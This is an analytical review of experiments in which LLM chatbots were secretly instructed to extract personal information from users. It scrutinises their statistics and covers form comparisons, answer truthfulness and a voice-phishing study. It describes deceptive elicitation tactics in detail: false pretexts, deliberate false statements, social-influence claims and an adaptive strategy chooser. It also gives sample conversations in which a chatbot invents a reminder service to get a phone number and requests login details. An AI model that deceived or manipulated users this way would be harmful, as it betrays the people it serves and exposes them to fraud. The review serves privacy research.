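The choice of model had a small effect compared with the instructions. The Kruskal–Wallis statistic for the three models was 14.08. Dividing it by 501, as before, gives about 3% of the variation in ranks, compared with 44% for the instructions. Adding an instruction to ask would draw out far more personal information than replacing a small model with a large one. The researchers included the small models because an attacker could run them without a server. Each takes up less than 20 gigabytes, compared with about 130 for Llama 3 70B.

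It is also doubtful how much of that 3% is due to size. Mistral 7B collected the least personal information and also asked for it least often. In the researchers' coding, only 13% of its conversations fell in the band with the most frequent requests, compared with 67% for each of the Llama models. Mistral probably collected less because it was less consistent in following the instruction to ask. That may have more to do with how its developers trained it than with its size, since Llama 3 8B is almost as small and asked as often as the 70B version.

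This leaves the comparison between the two Llama models as the only good test of whether model size matters. They come from the same developer and generation, and they asked for personal information about equally often. The larger one collected more, with a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about once in 25 trials. The larger model may have phrased its questions better, or it may have given more useful replies that kept people talking. One pair of models and a borderline result are too little evidence to predict that disclosure will keep rising as models grow.

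### Chatbots compared with an optional form

To compare chatbots with the forms that websites have long used to collect personal information, Zhan and colleagues recruited another 50 people from Prolific and told them they were about to talk to a chatbot. They told participants that they could first provide some information about themselves for a more personalized experience, but that this was entirely optional. One button on the page led to the form and another skipped it.

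The form asked for 14 facts, including age, city, income level and religion, and ended with an open question about anything else that might help. The researchers had chosen the 14 from the facts people disclosed most often in the main trial. There was no personalized chatbot, and participants went straight from the form to an explanation of the study's real purpose.

The researchers compared these 50 people with the two groups from the main trial that had talked to the user-benefit and reciprocal chatbots running on Llama 3 70B.

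| | Optional form | User-benefit chatbot | Reciprocal chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People in the group | 50 | 40 | 43 |
| Disclosed any personal information | 12 (24%) | 39 (97.5%) | 40 (93%) |
| Disclosed something beyond the 14 facts | 3 (6%) | 37 (92.5%) | 39 (91%) |
| Completed every field | 3 (6%) | does not apply | does not apply |
| Average share of the chatbot's questions answered | does not apply | 84% | 88% |

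The gap in how many people disclosed anything is far too large to be due to chance. With 12 out of 50 people disclosing something, the true rate for this form is plausibly between about 14% and 37%, far below 93%. The open answers also differed in depth. All three people who answered the form's open question wrote a single sentence, for example that they liked country music, while people who talked to the chatbots described their families, living arrangements and health.

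But the comparison is weaker evidence about chatbots than it appears, because the researchers recruited the form group separately, after the main trial, instead of randomly assigning people to a form or a chatbot. The two samples were similar in age and gender, but about half of the form group were white, compared with 71% of the main sample. Differences like this could explain some of the gap of 70 percentage points but are unlikely to explain all of it.

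Refusing was also easier with the form than in the chat. People could skip the whole form with one click, and 38 of the 50 did. The chat had no such button, so anyone who preferred not to answer had to ignore or decline each request. People who talked to a chatbot were also getting help with a topic they had chosen, while the form group had no topic to discuss and had so far received only a promise. Some chatbot users would have disclosed something even if the chatbot had asked nothing, since it is hard to get advice about a honeymoon, for example, without mentioning that you are getting married.

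The figures for how fully people responded have a different problem, which is that they don't measure the same thing for the form and the chatbots. Zhan and colleagues report in the main text that 6% of people given the form responded to every request for information, compared with more than 80% of those who talked to a chatbot. According to the appendix, 6% is the share of people who completed every field, but the chatbot figures, 84% and 88%, are the average share of questions that people answered.

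A person who filled in 13 of the form's 15 fields would count as a failure by the first measure and would score 87% by the second. The difference can be large. Suppose a chatbot asks ten questions and each person has an 84% chance of answering any one of them, regardless of the others. The chance of answering all ten is 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. Some people answer everything and others very little, so the share who answer all ten would probably be higher, but there is no reason to expect it to be above 80%. A fair comparison would use the average share of form fields that people filled in. Since most of the group skipped the form, that figure would also be low, and the chatbots' figure would very likely still be higher.

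Forms can also collect much more personal information than this one did. In *The privacy economics of voluntary over-disclosure in Web forms*, Preibusch, Krol and Beresford (2012) gave 1,500 people in the United States a form with ten optional questions and two check questions, and paid them whether or not they answered. According to Lifehacker, 57% gave their date of birth and 82% gave health information. These people had accepted a paid task that consisted of a form, while Zhan and colleagues' participants expected a chatbot and were shown a form first. The 24% should therefore not be generalized to other forms, since it comes from a single form with a prominent way to avoid it.

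A small experiment that asked people the same kind of question in both formats found a much smaller difference. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) had 41 people, mostly students and staff at a university, answer ten questions from a chatbot and ten in an online form. The questions came from fixed lists about pets, graduation ceremonies or morning routines, and each person got a different topic in each format. The researchers scored every answer from 0 (revealed nothing) to 2 (revealed more than the question required). People revealed only slightly more to the chatbot than in the form.

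This experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversational format, because the same people used both formats and neither was easier to skip. But its chatbot was a poor conversationalist by the standards of the 502-person trial. It used a model with 400 million parameters to reword questions from the list and add short comments, and it sometimes had to change the subject abruptly to reach the next question. Ive and colleagues also told participants that the study was about privacy, promised them anonymity and invited them to answer "I prefer not to say" whenever they liked. These conditions could have narrowed the gap by making people equally relaxed, or equally careful, in both formats.

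The two experiments suggest that asking a question in a chat window does little by itself to make people reveal more. The chatbots in the 502-person trial could also follow up on an answer, and they had people's attention because they were helping with something. To find out how much each of these factors contributes, researchers would have to assign people at random to a form or a chatbot, ask both groups for the same facts, and make it equally easy for both to decline.

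## Were the answers true?

The disclosure counts in the 502-person trial include both true and false answers. If people lie more to some chatbots than to others, the chatbot that collects the most items may not collect the most true ones. The King's College London press release, which gives the figure of 12.5 times, doesn't mention false answers.

Some answers may not have been serious. One participant told a chatbot running on Llama 3 70B that they liked to dance with squirrels. The chatbot called this an interesting hobby and asked whether they had family or roommates to share it with. Zhan and colleagues cite the exchange as an example of the larger model's richer conversation, but the participant was quite possibly joking. Software that looks for hobbies would probably still have counted the answer as one.

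### Checking the answers against recruitment records

After the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that they had given the chatbot false information, and how much they agreed that they had given it incomplete information. Those who had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot were significantly more likely to report both than those who had talked to a benign or reciprocal one.

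Anyone willing to lie to a chatbot might also lie in a questionnaire, so the researchers checked a sample. They randomly picked 70 people who had reported giving false data and 70 who had reported giving real data, then compared what these people had told the chatbot with records held by Prolific, the website that supplied the participants. Those records cover age, gender, ethnicity, country of residence, employment status and student status. The researchers also treated obvious inventions, such as a request to be called "Mr. T", as false.

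| What people reported | Sampled | Could be checked | Report was accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They gave false data | 70 | 41 | 40 |
| They gave real data | 70 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 140 | 61 | 57 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that 93% of the people they could check had reported their own behaviour honestly:

(40 + 17) / (41 + 20) = 57 / 61 ≈ 93%

Of the 61 people, 43 had told the chatbot something that didn't match, and 40 of them admitted it. The figure of 43 is high only because the researchers chose half of their sample from people who said they had lied, so it doesn't show how common lying was in the whole trial or what share of answers were true.

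The 93% also combines people who admitted giving false data with people who said they had been honest. Nearly everyone in the first group had given false data, which is unsurprising, since people have little reason to confess to a lie they didn't tell. Claims of honesty are a harder test. Of the 20 people in the second group whose answers the researchers could check, 3 had given answers that didn't match their Prolific profiles. With so few people, the true mismatch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Some of the three may have told the truth, if they had moved or changed jobs since they last updated their profiles.

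The researchers could not check 79 of the 140 people, including 50 of the 70 who said they had given real data. Many of those 50 may have told the chatbot very little, especially if they had talked to a benign one. But the check can't show whether the rest were honest, and even a matching age and country doesn't show that a person told the truth about their income or health.

### Which chatbots people lied to

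The researchers confirmed the admitted lies of 40 people. Of these, 16 had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a user-benefit one, 4 to a reciprocal one and 3 to a benign one. The four groups in the trial were about the same size, so the gap between the first two and the last two is wide.

The method of checking may partly explain why only four lies to reciprocal chatbots were confirmed. Prolific's records can be used to catch a false age given to a direct chatbot, but not a made-up story told to a reciprocal chatbot about how someone met their partner. People may therefore have lied to reciprocal chatbots more often than the confirmed cases suggest.

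All 502 people answered the questionnaire, so it doesn't have this weakness, and its results suggest the same conclusion. But it doesn't give the share of answers that were false either. Someone who answers three questions has fewer chances to lie than someone who answers ten, so a chatbot that collects less will tend to receive fewer lies even if people are no more honest with it.

In their conference slides, Zhan and colleagues describe the benign and reciprocal chatbots as receiving comparable levels of false data. The reciprocal chatbot collected far more items, so a similar amount of false data would be a smaller share of what people told it. The comparison may therefore understate how honest people were with the reciprocal chatbot.

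### What false and vague answers looked like

Some participants told the chatbot they were making things up. One gave a direct chatbot the name Josh and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". Others told direct or user-benefit chatbots to call them Knight, Ceey or Anonymous. The researchers found no such statements in conversations with benign or reciprocal chatbots.

More often, people kept their answers vague. One said they were "between the ages of 21-25", another said they came from a small city, and a third said he was a man from Europe but preferred not to name his country. These answers may all have been true, and they show why the questionnaire asked about false and incomplete information separately.

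Some people also gave false answers on the optional form that the researchers gave to another 50 people. Of the 12 who filled in any of it, 4 gave details that didn't match their Prolific records, including all three who completed every field. Everyone could skip the form with one click, so these four can't have lied merely because they had no way to refuse.

With ordinary chatbots, people seem to protect themselves mostly by leaving things out. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 10 of 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support had withheld details, disguised them, or protected them in some other way. One shared most of their thoughts as long as they had removed identifying details. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), students described how they could protect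 sensitive information when using ChatGPT. Before trying the study's privacy tool, all of them mentioned leaving the information out and only one mentioned faking it.

Users who don't want to give their name can leave it out unless a chatbot asks for it. If it asks directly, they have to ignore the question, refuse or make something up, and a false name may be the least awkward way to keep the conversation going. This could be one reason why users gave the direct and user-benefit chatbots so many false names.

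### What a vague answer still reveals

Participants in the trial were between 19 and 75 years old. Someone who says they are between 21 and 25 has ruled out 52 of those 57 possible ages, and an advertiser or a scammer may not need to know more. The man from Europe declined to name his country but still gave his sex and continent. "Josh" withheld his real name and made clear that the one he gave was false, but everything else he told the chatbot may have been true.

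A model can also combine partial facts to infer what a person left out, as Staab and colleagues showed with Reddit comments. Zhan and colleagues warn that people may overestimate how much a misleading answer protects them, but add that researchers have hardly studied how false details affect such inferences. Naming a false country could make a model's inferences badly wrong, whereas a vague answer like "Europe" only gives it less information.

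Vagueness has a downside for the user too. A woman interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) kept her questions about sexual and reproductive health general and accepted that she would get general information back.

### When people lie on forms

Earlier research on web forms helps explain why people might lie more to some chatbots than to others. Ramokapane, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Truth or Dare*, had 827 people answer questions in order to buy discounted cinema tickets. Each person got 20 questions from a pool of 50, which ranged from their favourite film to their passport number, and couldn't skip any. After each question they rated how truthful their answer had been, from 1 to 7. The researchers treated ratings below 4 as untruthful, and 14.4% of the 16,540 answers fell into that category. The rate varied enormously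 between questions:

| Question | Untruthful answers, including written refusals |
| --- | --- |
| Last four digits of credit card | 73.6% |
| Phone number | 54.2% |
| Full name | 23.5% |
| Date of birth | 14.9% |
| Annual income | 14.6% |
| Serious illnesses | 7.8% |
| Country of residence | 2.3% |
| Gender | 1.1% |

People were more protective of facts that could identify them, or let someone contact them or use their money, than of their income or illnesses. Some of the lies were partly true. Of the 51 people who gave a false date of birth, 21 gave the right year with the wrong day or month, often 1 January, and so revealed their age almost exactly.

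Apart from age, the facts that Prolific could confirm in the 502-person trial are mostly ones that few people lied about on the cinema form. A participant might have passed the check on gender and country and still given a false name or phone number.

Discomfort was by far the best predictor of lying. Participants rated discomfort and relevance on the same seven-point scale, and in the researchers' statistical model, a one-point increase in discomfort had nearly nine times the effect of a one-point decrease in relevance. Relevance may matter more when people decide what to leave out. One student in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) removed names and social security numbers from a housing contract before giving it to a chatbot, because they weren't important for the task.

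*Fairly truthful* (Malheiros, Preibusch and Sasse, 2013) also found that relevance had little consistent effect on honesty. In the study, 2,720 people in the United States filled in what looked like a credit card company's market survey. A separate university questionnaire then asked how truthful they had been and what they had thought of each question. For 11 of the 15 facts, people who considered the question fair said they had answered more truthfully. People who considered a fact less sensitive also said they had answered more truthfully for 6 of the 8 facts with sensitivity ratings.

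Malheiros and colleagues could also compare some of the answers directly. Of the 1,477 people who gave the company a date of birth and later told the university their age, 21% gave answers that didn't match. Only 17 of 641 people (3%) gave a different gender the second time. Some mismatches were probably mistakes, but mistakes alone are unlikely to explain why age differed so much more often than gender.

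In the 502-person trial, people rated the direct and user-benefit chatbots' requests as less relevant and less justified than the reciprocal chatbot's. "Justified" is close to what Malheiros and colleagues meant by fair, so their results fit the pattern of lying in the trial. If fairness explains that pattern, the reciprocal chatbot's empathy may have mattered less than asking questions that followed from the conversation.

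Neither form study can establish this, because the ratings came from the same people who gave the answers. Someone who lied may later call the question unfair to excuse the lie. Ramokapane and colleagues also acknowledge that asking people how truthful they had been may have suggested that lying was allowed.

### Less information, but more of it true?

When Zhan and colleagues write that reciprocal chatbots elicit "less but more truthful data", they could mean that a larger share of the answers was true, or that the chatbots ended up with more true facts in total. An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that a direct chatbot and a reciprocal chatbot each talk to 100 people, and that people are much more honest with the reciprocal one:

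| Invented example | Items collected | Share true | True items | False items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct chatbot | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 400 |
| Reciprocal chatbot, collecting somewhat less | 700 | 90% | 630 | 70 |
| Reciprocal chatbot, collecting much less | 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 |

With 700 items, the reciprocal chatbot collects 30% less than the direct one and still learns more true facts. With 500 items, people are just as honest with it, but it learns less. If n is the number of items and t the share that are true, the reciprocal chatbot comes out ahead only when

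n(reciprocal) / n(direct) > t(direct) / t(reciprocal)

Suppose the answers to the direct chatbot were as truthful as those on the cinema form, about 86%. Even if everything people told the reciprocal chatbot was true, it would have to collect more than 86% as many items to learn more true facts. It collected significantly fewer items in the trial, so it may well have learned fewer true facts overall.

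Someone collecting the information might still prefer the reciprocal chatbot, because they usually can't tell which answers are false. At the invented rates, and if each answer is true or false independently of the others, a profile of five facts would be entirely correct 59% of the time (0.9⁵) with the reciprocal chatbot and 8% of the time (0.6⁵) with the direct one. People who lie probably lie about several things at once, which would make the gap smaller.

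The trial gives reasonable evidence that fewer people lied to reciprocal chatbots than to the other instructed ones. To confirm that reciprocal chatbots also collected more truthful data, the researchers would need to report, for each kind of chatbot, how many stated facts they could check and how many of those were true, with vague answers counted separately. They could do much of this without a new experiment by checking every age, gender and country stated in the 502 conversations against Prolific's records. For health or income, they would need reliable answers from another source.

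To protect the anonymity of their 84 participants, Shuning Zhang and colleagues didn't check the answers in *Power of Words*. The participants said at the debriefing that they had used genuine information. This deserves some weight, because 17 of the 20 people who made a similar claim in the larger trial passed the check. But the researchers concede that some answers may have been fictitious. They were also trying to obtain financial details and login credentials, and people were especially likely to falsify or refuse to give card digits and usernames on the cinema form.

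## Can a chatbot obtain one chosen kind of information?

People in the 502-person trial mostly told the chatbots easy facts, such as their age and hobbies, but hobbies are of little use to a fraudster who needs a phone number or a login. The main test of targeted elicitation (trying to obtain one chosen kind of information) on real people is the 84-person study in *Power of Words*. Its results are good evidence that a chatbot obtains far more of one kind of information when it targets it. They are much weaker evidence about which strategy works best, and the headline increase of 205.4% depends on the choice between two baselines.

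### Four ways of leading up to a question

People used elicitation long before chatbots existed. NCIS, the US Navy's criminal investigation service, defines it in a staff leaflet as using ordinary conversation to get targeted information from someone without disclosing the real purpose. The researchers wrote instructions for four elicitation strategies.

A chatbot using the "facilitate" strategy moves gradually from an easy topic to a private one. It might chat about the user's weekend, remark that many people find it hard to stop thinking about work, and then ask what the user does for a living.

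With "confront", the chatbot says something wrong about the user, who then corrects it. For example, when a user asks for a restaurant for a special occasion, the chatbot might say it will look for fine dining, and the user might reply that their budget is modest. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021) warns people with security clearances that someone may do the same to them, knowingly making a false statement so that they will correct it.

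With "social influence", the chatbot cites what other people do. For example, it mentions that many people have been talking about fitness lately and asks whether the user follows any health routine. With "deceive", it gives a false pretext, such as claiming to need the information for a service it can't provide.

The last of these strategies overlaps with the second, because the researchers' instructions for the pretext strategy also call for misleading claims that the user will want to correct. It is therefore hard to attribute a difference in their results to either trick.

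The four names come from *23 Ways to Nudge* (Caraban, Karapanos and colleagues, 2019), a review of 71 articles on interactive technology. A nudge is a design choice that steers people without forbidding any option or changing their incentives much. The researchers left out the review's other two categories, "fear" and "reinforce", because they thought users would notice them.

Some of the strategies' names had a different meaning in the review. There, nudges that "confront" make people pause before they act, and several of them protect privacy. One browser extension delayed Facebook posts by ten seconds, and some users rewrote or abandoned them. The review does describe one experiment close to what the chatbots did, in which people disclosed more after a text message told them that 98% of other participants had fully answered a question. But Caraban and colleagues found no clear relation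 between the type of nudge and whether it worked. Success depended on how designers had applied the nudge, which is a reason not to expect any one of the four strategies to work best everywhere.

### Choosing a strategy during the conversation

The adaptive chatbot could use all four strategies and chose one in each round. A language model read the conversation so far and estimated how willing the user was to share private information and how precise their answers were. A fixed rule then picked the strategy:

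| | Precise answers | Vague answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing to share | Drift toward the private topic | Cite what others do |
| Reluctant to share | State something false | Offer a false pretext |

Finally, the model judged how intrusive the planned reply would seem and softened the wording if necessary.

To test the estimates, the researchers compared the models' judgements of 200 existing chatbot conversations with those of a person trained in psychology. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa. The three models scored between 0.80 and 0.93, and two human judges scored 0.90 with each other.

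That agreement is impressive, but the human judges rated a user's motivation as high if the user's next message continued or extended the topic, which is slightly different from being eager to share personal information. Someone can be eager to keep talking about Python code without being eager to share their income.

The rule only loosely follows its sources. Caraban and colleagues also match nudges to motivation and ability, but they recommend "facilitate" nudges for people who are motivated but find the action difficult. The chatbot uses that strategy on people who are both willing and precise. They match social influence nudges to people who are able but unmotivated, while the chatbot cites other people to users who are willing but vague. The rule may still work, but only the study's own results can support it.

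### Who took part and what they were told

The researchers ran the study in November 2024 with 84 people, whom they recruited through posters in groups on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The participants' average age was 23.7, most were university students, and 50 had a background in engineering or technology.

The researchers tested seven approaches: the four strategies used alone, the adaptive chatbot, a chatbot that picked one of the four at random in each round, and the stealth baseline. The baseline had the same hidden goal and softened its replies in the same way, but used none of the four strategies. Each approach was tested with two kinds of goal, targeted and untargeted, which made 14 conditions with about six people in each.

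Every participant had nine conversations in Chinese, one for each combination of three settings (study, work and everyday life) and three language models. If the groups were equal, each condition had 54 conversations. Conversations averaged between five and six rounds, and participants could end them whenever they felt the chatbot had dealt with their question.

As in the 502-person trial, the researchers hid the purpose of the study. They warned participants that talking to chatbots could disclose private information, but not that these chatbots would encourage it. The warning may have made some people more careful, but the website looked like ChatGPT and was on a university's server, which may have reassured them. Participants could leave at any time and still receive their 90 yuan. When the researchers explained the real purpose at the end, no participant asked to have their data deleted.

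To protect participants, the researchers also used software to find and replace personal details. The software included Presidio, whose results agreed poorly with a human coder's in the 502-person trial, so it may have missed many details.

Two researchers counted disclosures by hand, sorting them into six kinds of information. Both coded the same fifth of the conversations, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.85, and one then coded the rest.

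### What targeting changed

A targeted conversation counted as a success if the user disclosed at least one item of the kind the chatbot was instructed to obtain. The table shows how often users disclosed each kind of information, depending on which kind the chatbot targeted.

| Kind of information | Chatbot wanted anything personal | Chatbot wanted a different kind | Chatbot wanted this kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
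| Lifestyle and behaviour | 89% | 76–91% | 98% |
| Social and economic | 42% | 6–17% | 53% |
| Tracking | 19% | 2–18% | 66% |
| Financial | 18% | 8–15% | 60% |
| Medical and health | 20% | 8–26% | 55% |
| Authenticating | 0% | 0–4% | 44% |

Lifestyle information had the highest success rate, 98.4%, but targeting made little difference, because people mentioned their habits in almost nine out of ten conversations even when the chatbot had no particular target. Targeting mattered far more for authenticating data, meaning information that proves who someone is. Chatbots that sought it had a 43.7% success rate, while untargeted chatbots never obtained any. Financial and tracking information also became more than three times as common when a chatbot sought it.

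These are the most convincing results in the study because they compare about 42 people whose chatbots had a target with about 42 whose chatbots had none, instead of six with six, and the differences are mostly large. The researchers' statistics also imply that the same 42 people faced all six targets. If so, people who rarely mentioned money when the chatbot had a different target mentioned it in most conversations when the target was financial information.

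The most likely explanation is that the targeted chatbot asked for this information. An untargeted chatbot can meet its goal by learning about hobbies and has no reason to bring up logins. The table therefore can't show that getting the information required a clever strategy. The researchers also don't say which authenticating data people gave, so 43.7% is not the share of conversations in which someone typed a password.

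Chatbots that targeted one kind of information did not obtain less of the other kinds. They obtained an average of 3.1 to 3.4 items per conversation, depending on the model, compared with 2.0 to 2.4 for untargeted chatbots. The researchers' averages contradict their statement that untargeted chatbots obtained a higher volume of disclosures.

The setting also affected the results of targeted chatbots, which obtained an average of 0.89 targeted items in conversations about study, 0.76 about work and 0.54 about everyday life. The researchers suggest that study and work offer more natural openings for questions about money or achievements. The setting made no significant difference with untargeted chatbots, presumably because people reveal some personal fact whatever the topic.

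### Where the 205.4% comes from

The researchers report that chatbots with a strategy succeeded in 61.7% of targeted conversations and the stealth baseline in 20.2%. The first rate is 205.4% higher than the second. A few lines later, when they compare the strategies one by one, they give the baseline's success rate as 32.7% and don't explain the difference. The six strategies' individual success rates also average 57.1%, not 61.7%.

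| Average with a strategy | Stealth baseline | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 61.7% | 20.2% | 205% |
| 57.1% | 20.2% | 183% |
| 61.7% | 32.7% | 89% |
| 57.1% | 32.7% | 75% |

The researchers may have averaged over people in one place and over kinds of information in another. The 205.4% increase compares the higher of the two averages with the lower of the two baselines. Using the figures from the strategy comparison gives an increase of about 75%. That would still be a substantial effect, but the baseline came from only about six people, and its two values differ by roughly seven conversations.

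For untargeted goals, the researchers report that the share of conversations with any disclosure rose by 60.6%, from 53.5% to 85.9%. The number of items disclosed per conversation rose by only 31%, from 1.73 to 2.26.

None of these figures measures the difference from an ordinary chatbot, because the stealth baseline was also trying to collect information. The researchers chose it partly because Zhan and colleagues had already found that people disclose little to a benign chatbot. But that trial used different participants, language and counting methods, so its benign group can't serve as a baseline here.

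### Did the adaptive chatbot do best?

The adaptive chatbot had the highest success rate. The researchers also give the average number of targeted items for four of the approaches:

| Approach | Success rate | Average targeted items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | 73.3% | 1.02 |
| False pretext | 63.3% | 0.96 |
| Random choice of strategy | 56.8% | not stated |
| Citing others | 53.5% | 0.31 |
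| Drifting from an easy topic | 49.5% | 0.96 |
| False statement | 46.2% | not stated |
| Stealth baseline | 32.7% | not stated |

Each condition had about six people, so one person supplied about a sixth of its conversations and could shift its disclosure rate by up to nearly 17 percentage points. The lowest disclosure rate among participants was about an eighth of the highest. One unusually open or guarded participant could therefore reverse the order of several approaches.

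The comparison with random choice is the only real test of whether reading the user's state helps, because both chatbots chose from the same four strategies. The adaptive chatbot did 16.5 points better, a difference that about one participant could account for. It obtained nearly the same number of targeted items as two strategies that never adapted.

The two results for citing others can't both be right if they use the same unit. If 53.5% of conversations contained at least one targeted item, the average must be at least 0.535 items per conversation, but the researchers report 0.31. Citing others also had a higher success rate than drifting but a far lower average number of items. Lifestyle information has the same problem, with a success rate of 98.4% and an average of 0.82 items. The averages may use a different unit from the success rates, but the researchers describe both as figures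 per conversation for lifestyle information.

Their main statistical test also overstates how much evidence they had. It uses a ratio called F, which compares the variation between approaches with the variation within them. F was 16.5, with 244 degrees of freedom for the variation within approaches. Those degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent observations minus the number of groups, so the researchers seem to have treated about 251 results as independent. But these came from only about 42 people. Someone who won't discuss money in one conversation probably won't in the next, so nine conversations with one person provide less evidence than one conversation with each of nine people.

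Counting people instead would leave 42 − 7 = 35 degrees of freedom. In the worst case, where all of a person's results were identical, the ratio would shrink to

F = 16.5 × 35 / 244 ≈ 2.4

which is almost exactly the usual threshold for statistical significance. People's results certainly varied, so a proper test would give something between 2.4 and 16.5. The approaches probably did differ, then, although the researchers' p-value of less than 0.001 makes this look more certain than it is. Even a clearly significant result would only mean that some of the seven approaches differed, not that the adaptive one was the best.

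### GPT-4o wrote every reply

The researchers conclude that the attack works with OpenAI's GPT-4o and two openly available models from Alibaba, Qwen-72B and the much smaller Qwen-7B. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three. The average number of targeted items was 0.63 with GPT-4o, 0.77 with Qwen-72B and 0.75 with Qwen-7B.

However, the three models only did the planning, such as estimating the user's state, choosing a strategy and making the reply less intrusive. GPT-4o wrote the responses in every condition so that differences in writing quality would not affect how much people disclosed. This was a sensible way to isolate the planning, but no participant talked to a chatbot that ran entirely on a small model.

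The researchers nonetheless take the result as a sign that small, openly available models are enough for such an attack. The 502-person trial is better evidence, since its small models wrote their own replies. Those models collected personal information, though they were not told to seek one particular kind and one of them often failed to ask.

### A phone number given and a password refused

The researchers published two conversations, paraphrased and with some details changed. In one, a student wanted help managing their time before final exams. The chatbot recommended the Pomodoro technique, in which people work in short timed blocks, and asked what distracted them most. The student named an online game. The chatbot then offered to set up personalized reminders, for which it would need a phone number. The student liked the idea and gave one, and the chatbot replied that the reminders were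 ready. There was no reminder service, and nobody checked whether the number was real.

The chatbot took only two replies to reach its request. The student had been forthcoming and specific, so under the researchers' rule the chatbot should have kept moving gradually toward the private topic, but it used a false pretext instead. Perhaps the model classified the student as reluctant, but the example doesn't clearly show the benefit of reading a user's state. It does show that a successful request can look ordinary, since many real services need a phone number to send reminders.

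In the other conversation, an employee wanted to organize project files for a team. The chatbot asked which tools they used, and the employee named an internal company system. The chatbot said other professionals found this system hard to connect to outside tools, and the employee agreed it was very annoying. The chatbot then claimed that it could connect to the system and sync the files if it had the employee's login details. The employee refused, because sharing a work password was against company policy. The chatbot praised the policy and went back to asking about the files.

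(The researchers introduce this as a failed attempt to get a personal ID number, but the conversation they print is about a password.)

A rule about passwords was enough for the employee to refuse even without seeing through the pretext or suspecting the chatbot. One conversation can't show how often such rules protect people, and the employee may have had other reasons for refusing.

### Rules and warnings in an experiment with phone calls

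Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) studied vishing, or phishing by voice, in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. They connected GPT-4 Turbo to software for recognizing and producing speech, and had it call 240 people who were playing the secretary of an invented company. They varied the rules these people had received.

Each person received three calls. Two were harmless, and in the third the caller tried to obtain one item by posing as someone with a reason to need it. The caller obtained the chief executive's direct phone number from 49 of 80 people (61%), the secretary's social security number from 40 of 80 (50%), and the secretary's username and password from 35 of 80 (44%). Overall, 124 of the 240 people (52%) disclosed the item.

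The instructions made a large difference. The researchers gave four groups of 60 people increasingly strong warnings:

| What participants heard beforehand | Disclosed the item |
| --- | --- |
| Be professional | 77% |
| Secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 38% |
| A stronger warning, and news that phone scammers had already targeted the company | 33% |

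Naming examples reduced disclosure about as much as the general warning had. This fits the case of the employee, who had a rule about that exact item. The researchers ran the four groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so the evidence is weaker, but the drop is too large to be due to chance alone.

The percentages are a poor guide to what people would tell a chatbot about their own lives. All the information was invented, so participants lost nothing by giving it away, and their role was to help callers. They could also easily avoid answering without refusing or lying. Of the 116 people who withheld the item, 48 did this, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or suggesting an email to the company's general address. Someone asking a chatbot for help with exams couldn't pass the request on like this and would have to turn it down themselves.

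## Which features of a conversation make people disclose more?

The reciprocal chatbot in the 502-person trial combined several friendly features. Other researchers have varied one or two features at a time, mostly with chatbots or web forms that had no hidden goal. People seem to reveal a little more when a chatbot talks about itself first, when easy questions come before sensitive ones, and when they hear that most other people answered. These effects are much smaller than the effect of asking at all, and there is hardly any evidence about empathy on its own.

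Some experiments counted the questions people answered or the words they wrote, while others asked people how comfortable they had been or how close they felt to the chatbot. Feeling comfortable or close is not the same as disclosing something. Reply length is also an imperfect measure of disclosure, because someone can reveal an epilepsy diagnosis in seven words or write a hundred about a film without revealing much.

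### When the chatbot talks about itself

The idea that people might disclose more to a computer that discloses first predates language models. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that reciprocity and the order of the questions both affected whether people revealed intimate information to a computer. According to *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026), the computer displayed a fact about itself before each question. For example, before asking what had been the person's biggest disappointment in life, it displayed a message that it could run at speeds of up to 266 MHz but seldom reached its full potential because its users rarely needed this. People disclosed more after such messages than when they got only the questions.

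A processor speed is not very personal information, and people may not have felt that they owed the computer anything for sharing it. The remark about unused potential also leads naturally into a question about disappointment, so it may just have helped people think of an answer.

Lee and colleagues (2020) compared chatbots that shared more or less about themselves. *Dialoging Resonance* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports that people in that study revealed deeper thoughts and more feelings on sensitive topics to the chatbot that shared more.

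Liang and colleagues tried to find out which kind of sharing matters. They recruited 372 film lovers online and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of a chatbot, which talked with them about films and the Covid-19 pandemic. One version shared nothing about itself beyond facts, such as having watched *Titanic*. Another added opinions, and a third added feelings and empathy. The fourth started with facts and moved to opinions or feelings only after the user had done so. The chatbot's lines came mostly from templates, and a small language model supplied replies to what the user had just said.

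People wrote more after the chatbot had given an opinion or expressed a feeling:

| What the chatbot had just shared | Average reply about films | Average reply about Covid-19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fact | 6.7 words | 9.7 words |
| An opinion | 8.5 words | 11.5 words |
| A feeling | 8.9 words | 12.4 words |

Replies were about 30% longer after the chatbot shared a feeling than after it shared a fact, a difference of only two or three words. The difference in length between replies to opinions and replies to feelings was not statistically significant. The researchers also trained software to classify each reply into one of four levels: nothing personal, a fact, an opinion or a feeling. More replies contained opinions or feelings after the chatbot shared them, although people usually stayed a level or two below the chatbot.

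This is evidence about behaviour, but it has weaknesses. The software counted a reply as emotional if it contained an exclamation mark, an emoji or a word like "wow", so people who copied a livelier style would have seemed to disclose more. Liang and colleagues also sorted the replies by what the chatbot had just said, not by which version of the chatbot people had talked to. The chatbot may have expressed feelings at points that invited longer answers anyway, and random assignment doesn't rule that out. Their tests also treated each reply as independent, even though the 1,855 replies in one comparison came from at most 282 people.

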